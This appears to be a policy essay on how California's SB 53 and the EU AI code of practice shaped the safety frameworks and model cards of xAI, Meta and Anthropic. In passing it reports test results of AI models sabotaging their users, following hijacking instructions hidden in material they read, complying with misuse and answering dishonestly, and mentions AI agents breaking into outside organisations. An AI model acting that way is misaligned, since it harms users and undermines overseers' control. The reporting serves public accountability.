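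But the additions have little substance. xAI assigned the audits, for example, to the risk owners, who are also responsible for reducing the risks. A company could write most of the new sentences without changing how it works. xAI left both numerical limits and all the "may" steps unchanged.

xAI wrote that "for internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout", without qualifying this with "may" or "where appropriate". If xAI gave its engineers wide use of a new model without such a review, it would be breaking its own framework and therefore the law. Here SB 53 seems to have produced a firm promise that did not exist before, although only people inside the company would know if xAI broke it.

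The June version is harder to judge because its commitments are firmer but less specific. xAI now "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. It carries out a full risk assessment at least once a year and has added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. But the June version drops the two limits, the list of benchmarks, and the steps towards a biological weapon at which xAI's models refuse to help. It also mentions "risk tiers" without defining them. The Attorney General could have asked xAI for its answer rate on restricted questions and compared it with the December text's limit of 1 in 20, but under the June text he would have to argue about what "acceptable" means.

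SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, and this revision is consistent with that. A more innocent possibility is that xAI simply followed the structure of the European code, and it may have given European regulators a fuller version with figures. Losing the MASK limit also matters little, because the limit constrained nothing.

The June document does not list its changes or give the justification that SB 53 requires for material ones. It also does not make clear whether it replaces the December framework or applies alongside it. If it replaces the December framework, xAI needed to justify the changes somewhere else, and the missing passage on third parties would leave one of the ten subjects almost unaddressed.

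Both 2025 versions of xAI's framework let employees report breaches of it anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. The June version has no such promise. The omission matters less because SB 53 gives staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation whatever the framework contains, but other employees may have lost some protection.

### Late reports

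xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". Since 1 January 2026, the law has also required the company to publish each card by the day the model is released.

| Model | Release | Model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
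| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 | Four weeks |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April 2026, as a beta | By June 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |
| Grok 4.6 | By August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Unclear |

The March date comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article by the certification company AI CERTs, which is not a strong source. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) supports the order of events, since xAI wrote there that the model was already "publicly available through our consumer web and mobile apps". Wheatley (2026) covered the Grok 4.5 launch in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* six days before the date on that model's card. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Grok 4.3?* (2026) dates the Grok 4.3 beta to 17 April and cites a model card, but does not date the card.

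Unless xAI had published earlier versions of these reports, it missed the legal deadline at least twice in the first seven months. It could try to defend the Grok 4.20 delay by calling the early release a test, because SB 53 does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would be hard to argue about a model open to developers in general.

xAI's reporting improved most before the company had any legal duty to report. It went from publishing no model card in July 2025 to publishing the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on the day of release in November, six weeks before the law applied. Its reports then became less punctual under the law. This is awkward for the law's supporters, although six models are too few to show a trend.

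### What the reports contain

The Grok 4.20 card is serious, though only eight pages long. In it, xAI referred to its framework and published several unflattering results. When testers asked the model to act as an agent in fraud, cybercrime or harassment, it complied in 30% of cases. It followed hijacking instructions hidden in material it was reading 33% of the time. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, twice as often as Grok 4. In a sabotage test, it acted against its user in 14% of scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4.

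Readers would not have known any of this in July 2025. According to the card, outside evaluators also received an early version of the model and tested its refusals and its tendency to deceive. xAI had removed its commitment to outside testing of safeguards the previous August, so it did more here than its framework required. xAI did not name the evaluators or publish their findings.

The card omits an important figure, the share of restricted questions that the model answered. The December framework, in force at the time, allowed release only if that share was below 1 in 20. xAI wrote only that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". That could mean 99% or 94%, and at 94% the model would have failed. SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework, and no result seems more relevant than this one. The card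 also omits the release date, which the law requires.

On the same day, 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview. Length alone proves little, but the methods also differ. xAI measured dangerous biological knowledge mostly with multiple-choice tests, while Anthropic also ran trials of how much the model helped people with biological tasks. Anthropic's card also describes misbehaviour by early versions of the model inside the company, while xAI's covers only test scenarios. Both kinds of report can satisfy SB 53.

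By July the reports had changed. xAI's 22-page *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its "primary purpose" is to describe the model's capabilities, and about half of it compares Grok with rivals at coding, office work and similar tasks. It does not mention the framework. Outside firms ran some of the coding and office tests, but the card does not state whether any outsider tested the model for safety, although SB 53 requires large developers to disclose this. xAI may have published the missing information elsewhere.

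The safety tests had changed too:

- The sabotage test was gone, and the tests of controllability that remained covered dishonesty, bias and flattery.
- There was no test of harmful manipulation, although xAI had named it as one of four main risks in the framework it adopted two weeks earlier.
- The new test of honesty under pressure gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, against 27% for Grok 4.20. But xAI had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so the two figures are not comparable.
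- A new child-safety test found that the model complied with none of the harmful prompts. The April card had no separate figure for this.
- The card gave refusal rates of 97.9% for dangerous biology questions and 96.7% for chemistry.

The last two figures correspond to answer rates of about 2% and 3%. If the questions resemble those behind the old limit, Grok 4.5 would have met it easily. So xAI had just removed the limit from its framework when it published the kind of number that readers in April had needed.

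xAI also described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold", but neither the card nor the June framework gives a threshold. The only published figure to compare it with is an old one. In its February 2025 draft xAI had suggested, as an example, a limit of 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on that test with its safeguards on. The 65% was never a commitment, and a model can do well in such an exam and still refuse to help with a weapon. But a company that chooses its own thresholds can also abandon them, and readers then have no way to tell what "sub-threshold" means.

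Publication did help correct one presentation error. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce and exploit known software flaws, xAI first showed Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, with a footnote explaining that the Anthropic model had refused. The 20 July revision of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) replaced the zero with 78.1% and added Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, which moved Grok from first place to third. xAI took the new figures from its rivals' system cards, using results without safeguards where it could. It is harder for any company to mislead when several publish comparable results, so a law that makes them all publish helps even if each report is imperfect.

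In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed a similar plan and again listed no sabotage or manipulation test. Five days after the card's original date, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and dishonesty, and this time published a list of the changes. According to the card, xAI also used Grok 4.5 models to generate training examples for Grok 4.6. SB 53 covers this kind of internal use through confidential summaries to the state, so the public cannot tell what risks xAI considered.

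### The laws xAI fought

xAI has been willing to challenge AI laws in court. On 29 December 2025, the day before it published its California framework, it sued to block Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used for training. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI argued that this interfered with what Grok could say. Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May, before it took effect.

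xAI is not known to have sued over SB 53, and the content of the laws suggests why. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts about their training data that competitors might use. The Colorado act imposed a duty about results. SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise and allows it to redact trade secrets. xAI complied in December by adding some sentences to an existing document, which cost much less than a lawsuit would have.

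xAI's response to AB 2013 shows that it was willing to disclose little even under a more specific law. In a disclosure attached to the December framework, xAI named no datasets and listed its sources as public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data it generated itself. It put the total at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", the fragments of text that models train on.

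Low compliance costs may not be the only reason xAI has not sued over SB 53. Musk has warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and in 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. Suing over a milder version would have embarrassed him, and he may well approve of the law. So the lack of a suit is only weak evidence that SB 53 requires little of xAI.

The state used laws other than SB 53 for its most visible action against xAI. In January 2026, after users had Grok produce sexualised images of real women and of children, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and within days ordered xAI to stop. He relied on laws about intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices. SB 53 could not have helped him much, because such images are not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a developer could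 comply fully and still do serious harm of this kind. The child-safety test in the July card may be a response to the scandal, and SB 53 does not require it.

### How much of the change came from SB 53

SB 53 imposed no duty on xAI when it published its first model cards, so those cards were mainly a response to something else, possibly public criticism, the pending bill or the needs of business customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* catalogue page refers buyers to xAI's model card for details of the main risks, and describes safety tests that Microsoft carried out itself. A company that wants to sell through Microsoft has a commercial reason to publish a card even if no law requires one. That would also explain why xAI kept publishing cards but was relaxed about their dates, since a customer choosing a model can usually wait a week.

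The December additions, by contrast, repeat the statute's definition and address the items on its list, and neither customers nor European regulators had any reason to ask for them that week. The merger with SpaceX cannot explain them either, because it came later, in February 2026, though it might explain some of the changes that followed. By July the company was trading as SpaceXAI, was developing Grok with the coding company Cursor, and had adopted a new format for its cards that gave far more space to capabilities.

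The European code is the most likely cause of the June framework. xAI cited the code for the framework's terminology and choice of risks, and the framework took effect about a month before the European Commission could begin to enforce its rules for models like xAI's. xAI would probably have published a very similar framework even if American legislators had done nothing.

Little of xAI's publicly documented safety work can be traced to SB 53. The company had filters against questions about biological weapons by November 2025, before the law applied. The clearest later change concerns cyberattacks. In December xAI still relied on training Grok to refuse, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. In June it accepted that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it described filters and monitoring as well. That is a real improvement,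 but xAI's models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, which would be reason enough to add safeguards even without the law. There is no public example of xAI delaying a model because of the law. The internal reviews it promised in December might be an exception, but outsiders can't see them.

xAI's late reports were easy to detect, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report. Yet no SB 53 case against xAI over them has become public. Even the maximum penalty of $1 million for a late report would be trivial for a company of this size, while waiting for the report might delay a launch by days or weeks in a market where rivals release new models every month or two. The release-day deadline therefore constrains xAI only if the Attorney General enforces it, and his response to the images showed that he can act against the company within days.

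## Meta and the European Union's code of practice

Of the five best-known American developers, only Meta refused to sign any part of the European code that shaped xAI's latest framework. Meta is still subject to the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, and also has to comply with SB 53. Its conduct can therefore help separate the effects of the two laws, at least a little.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers therefore have a legal duty to reduce risk whatever they have promised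 in their frameworks, a duty that ARI found missing in California. But the article is short and doesn't specify which tests to run or how much to document.

The code of practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025) says they were due to finish by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show compliance with the act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it chose its own method.

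### What the safety chapter copies and what it adds

The chapter's first commitment, to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, would be familiar to any leading developer (the text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Unlike a Californian framework, it has to ensure that the risks are "acceptable", though each company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The table compares the chapter's main duties with developers' earlier practices, using the SaferAI scores where they help.

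| Duty in the safety chapter | Practice before the code |
|---|---|
| Adopt and follow a framework | Twelve companies had published one |
| Define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable | Thresholds were common, but no company scored 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate |
| Test models, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour | Capability tests were common; processes for finding unknown risks barely existed |
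| Apply safeguards and set a security goal | Common among the leaders |
| Give the regulator a report on each model | Public system cards; anything further was the company's choice |
| Use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Some companies did, on their own terms |
| Assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing risk | Seven of twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit |
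| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Left to each company |

The drafters took the framework, the thresholds and the model reports from AI companies, but much of the governance from elsewhere. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, traces the four responsibilities to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Few AI companies had anything similar. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Fifteen months after the code appeared, it was still not obvious what these responsibilities required, and the DG CNECT study advises companies on how to interpret them because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

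Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Assessing manipulation was not standard practice even among the leading developers. In April 2025, three months before the code made this assessment compulsory, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracked.

The code is also stricter than SB 53 about stolen models. A signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft only once it has led to death or injury.

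Signatories send the full model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore learn much more about a model than Californian officials do, while outside researchers may learn more from the document that California requires than from the European summaries.

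### A standard that can rise

A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. To avoid this, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". A company may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

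In the earlier example of three firms at 8, 7 and 3, a fixed floor of 6 raised only the third. If the floor were instead the best level anyone had shown to be possible, the second firm would have to rise by one point and the third by five. If the first firm then reached 9, the other two would have to follow, and the first could not return to 8. Even if all three firms lowered their practices together, the standard would not fall much, because a published method remains known after companies stop using it.

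Under SB 53, xAI could rely mainly on multiple-choice questions to test Grok 4.20's knowledge of dangerous biology. Under the code, the AI Office could ask why xAI did not also run trials with people, as Anthropic did, and xAI would need to show that its simpler test was enough.

The rule is still much looser than the arithmetic. "Often" leaves room for exceptions, no official list records the current state of the art, and experts disagree about which tests work. The AI Office would have to win that argument against a company that knows its own model far better than the Office does. Leading developers also have mixed incentives, because publishing an expensive new test may oblige their rivals to use it but may also commit them to using it themselves.

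The clause helps prevent lock-in because it does not freeze methods at their 2025 level and allows a company to do more than its rivals. The organisational parts are more static, since the four responsibilities will stay the same until somebody revises the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter, "as a minimum standard of practice", might shape expectations for AI companies worldwide.

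### Did the companies write their own rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained during the drafting that large AI companies had better access to the experts than civil society did. The final text partly supports that complaint. An earlier draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final list of four compulsory risks leaves it out. The duty to use outside evaluators also has exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

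The drafters replied in general terms. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they described "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They were defending their own work, so the code's text is better evidence.

The code goes beyond what companies had already accepted, because it includes open-ended testing, tolerable levels of risk and internal audit, which hardly any company had promised. Most leading companies then signed, but this does not show that the extra duties were no burden, since Article 55 bound them whether or not they signed, and signing brought legal certainty.

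The objection is stronger when it concerns verification. Companies assess their own models, and the AI Office depends largely on what they report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations" and call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. Industry may have lost some of the argument over what the code demands, but it may still benefit because compliance is hard to verify.

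### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, it accepted that part of the code "promotes AI safety" but called the other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach". It therefore has to show that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

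Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures going far beyond the AI Act. If copyright had been the only obstacle, Meta could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. Either Meta objected to that chapter as well, or it did not want to endorse the Commission's approach at all. Kaplan's statement fits both explanations, since he also argued that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

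A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "demonstrate compliance through other means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. The AI Office can therefore judge Meta against the code too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

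The act applies only to models on the EU market, and Meta has used that limit before. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

### The AI Office starts asking questions

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue (about $164 billion) is roughly $4.9 billion, almost 5,000 times the highest penalty for a violation of SB 53.

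The AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also asked those with systemic-risk models about Article 55. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

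Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The code goes further than SB 53 in most of these areas. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

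Companies that signed the code also faced such questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report, describes requests to two signatories. Both had volunteered documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers those incidents. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

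A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. Draft procedural rules would also let the AI Office restart the five-year period for imposing a fine by taking any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). No fine or restriction on a model under these rules has become public. Even so, the office was questioning companies three weeks after it gained its powers, while no case over xAI's late reports has become public in the eleven months SB 53 has been in force.

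### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 to keep a voluntary promise. Meta presents its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* as a response to the Seoul commitments. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced it with a 44-page document under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Readers can see from the change log at the end what Meta strengthened and weakened.

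| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced existing models | Those likely to be more capable than Meta's own in a dangerous area, or that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train |
| What makes a model high or critical risk | Mainly whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Mainly whether it could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
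| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered, with tests |
| Reports on new models | No defined requirement | Required, with a long list of contents |
| Responsibility | No named decision-makers | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta thus lowered the level of danger at which it reacts and softened the reaction. The lower threshold is an improvement, because very few models would be the unique cause of a catastrophe, but the softer reaction partly undoes it. Under the 2025 text, staff were also told to reduce a high risk to a moderate level, so a release with safeguards may already have been possible. The change from "Stop" is more clearly a weakening, because Meta will now continue developing a critical-risk model, provided that it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring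 the risk down to moderate or lower.

In the new framework, Meta promises to record a justification for each revision in the change log. The log describes the changes but gives no reasons for them. SB 53 also requires a justification. Meta could point to the blog post it published the next day, but there it calls the framework "more rigorous" and does not mention removing "Stop".

Meta also added numerical thresholds, in the same spring that xAI was about to remove its own. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it until it has undergone harder tests. That commitment is firm, but Meta's limits on how models behave are weaker. In Meta's example, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time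 when somebody is trying to break its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may revise them.

Meta's framework describes several lines of defence, board oversight and an internal team that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. But the same two executives assign a model's risk level and decide whether to release it. The review team would need considerable independence to overrule either executive, and Meta promises it only "sufficient access and resources".

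### Reports on the Muse models

The first model under the new framework was Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives the evidence behind the decision to launch. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Its later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that coordinates several agents to reason for longer, and places it in the same risk categories.

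This is clearly more than Meta published with its previous generation. The model card for Llama 4 described its testing for weapons and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs and gave no scores. Meta's disclosures have not improved steadily, however. In 2024 it reported trials of whether Llama 3 helped people to plan such attacks, but it published less in 2025, before any of these laws required more.

Meta's July report, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), states that the model reached the new high-risk threshold before safeguards were added, though not for loss of control. Meta added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model. Under the 2025 headings, the instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release". The case for release depends on tests that Meta designed and judged itself, but readers at least know that the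 model reached the threshold, and they can examine Meta's reasons for releasing it.

### Brussels, Sacramento or Meta's own choice

Meta's own explanation, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention any law. Meta argues that more capable models need stronger checks and says the new reports will show how it is meeting its standards. The framework's wording, however, suggests that Meta also took statutes into account.

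| Passage in Meta's framework | Closest legal source |
|---|---|
| A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later training | SB 53 |
| Summaries for the authorities of risks from internal use | SB 53 |
| Staff may report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, anonymously, and receive updates | SB 53 |
| A new assessment when the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence is "materially undermined", or after twelve months | EU code |
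| Human, financial and computing resources for the staff who manage risk | EU code |
| A published description of how each model should behave | EU code, which asks for one in the report to the regulator |

The European items are unlikely to be a coincidence. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer that draws primarily on the code, has sections on allocating resources and, in its November version, on what should trigger a new assessment of the framework. Meta had refused to sign the code but used some of its language. It may have done so to satisfy the AI Office, or because the code had become a convenient checklist for anyone writing such a document.

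But the framework does not follow the code throughout. It has no section on harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, and it treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research. Its computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The public document looks more like a Californian framework with European additions, though Meta may have given the AI Office a fuller one, since a non-signatory still has to show compliance somehow.

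California's law is also the better explanation for Meta's public report. The EU requires a report mainly for the regulator, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish one by the day of release. Meta published its report with Muse Spark, its first major launch after that duty began. The timing of Meta's framework fits this explanation less well. SB 53 had required a framework covering all ten subjects since 1 January, but the change log shows that Meta added its provisions on incident response only in April. Unless Meta had covered incident response in another document, it was three months late. xAI made its additions two days before the deadline, while Meta seems to have waited until it had a model to launch.

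Meta had commercial reasons to publish, too. It had long argued that its open models were transparent because outsiders could download and inspect them. It could not say this of Muse Spark, which it released without the weights, so a report became the main way to tell outsiders about the model. Meta has since started selling businesses access to its most capable models through a paid interface for developers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), and such customers tend to ask for safety documents. In 2025, Meta had also recruited heavily for its new AI laboratory from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where a system card was a normal part of a launch.

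Much of the Muse Spark report probably reflects those motives. For example, Meta included tests of ideological balance, which neither law requires. I think Meta would probably have published some kind of safety report in 2026 without SB 53, but not the internal-use summaries or the staff protections in their present form, because these follow the statute closely and do little to attract customers.

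In its framework, Meta promises a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is looser than the deadline in California's SB 53. If Meta finished a model before its report, as Google DeepMind and xAI both have, SB 53 would prohibit the launch even though Meta's own policy would allow it.

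## Whether the laws stop leaders from weakening their commitments

SB 53 did not prevent Meta from removing the word "Stop" from its framework three months after the law came into force. Supporters of the law had expected more, especially from the companies that had promised the most. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic predicted that under SB 53 the leading developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", even as models became more capable and competition grew. Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if it could not make a model safe.

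Anthropic predicted only that nobody could quietly drop "transparency practices", such as publishing a framework and system cards. It still publishes both, and it announced the February change in a long post, so the prediction has held as worded. But a company under competitive pressure has more to gain from relaxing an expensive safeguard than from withholding a document, so whether companies keep their safeguards is a better test of whether the law prevents backsliding.

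### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a promise not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

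Anthropic's new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table draws on the policy and on a comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI.

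| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | A delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A company commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks | No such threshold |
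| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Risk reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | A public report every three to six months, including some models in internal use |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full public review, but only of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons the same day. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards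 alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The new policy also describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

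Anthropic's old rules were about to become harder to meet. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Anthropic was open about this motive, writing that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Yet more capable models and stronger competition were the conditions under which it had expected SB 53 to protect commitments.

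Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta published its softened framework six weeks later, which is consistent with that fear, but it may well have planned the change already.

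The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". But he gave the company credit for honesty, because breaking a promise officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently just before a release.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a similar view. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge and explain why over two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used an escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted the company to argue that the added risk was small. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they criticised it for letting people believe that the pledge was binding.

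Readers complained that the new text seemed to leave no room for a pause outside the two scenarios in the table. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This gives some indication of its intentions, but Anthropic would still be keeping its word if it considered a pause and decided against it.

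### Why SB 53 did not stand in the way

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. In December, Anthropic chose a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for this purpose and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Rewriting the voluntary policy eight weeks after the law took effect therefore did not change Anthropic's legal duties.

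The division into two documents seems to have made little difference, however. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal document, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it published both on the first day. The law would have bound Anthropic to the old pledge only for the eight weeks before that, and Anthropic isn't known to have broken the pledge in that time.

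SB 53 also does not require frameworks to include a pause, so Anthropic had no duty to copy the pledge into its legal document. Anthropic does not mention a pause in either of its public summaries of that document, from December 2025 and July 2026.

European rules come closer to preserving the pledge. Anthropic signed the whole code of practice, which requires it to keep systemic risks "acceptable" by criteria it proposes itself. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reports that signatories must also give the AI Office each update within five business days. If Anthropic released a model in Europe after concluding that its risks were unacceptable, it could not defend the release by saying its rivals were no better, unless its criteria allowed for that. The AI Office would have to judge those criteria, probably without the public seeing the argument.

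### Two documents at each company

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI likewise published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document is both its legal framework in California and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code.

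| | Voluntary policy | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on pausing | Delays in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No pause mentioned in its public summaries |
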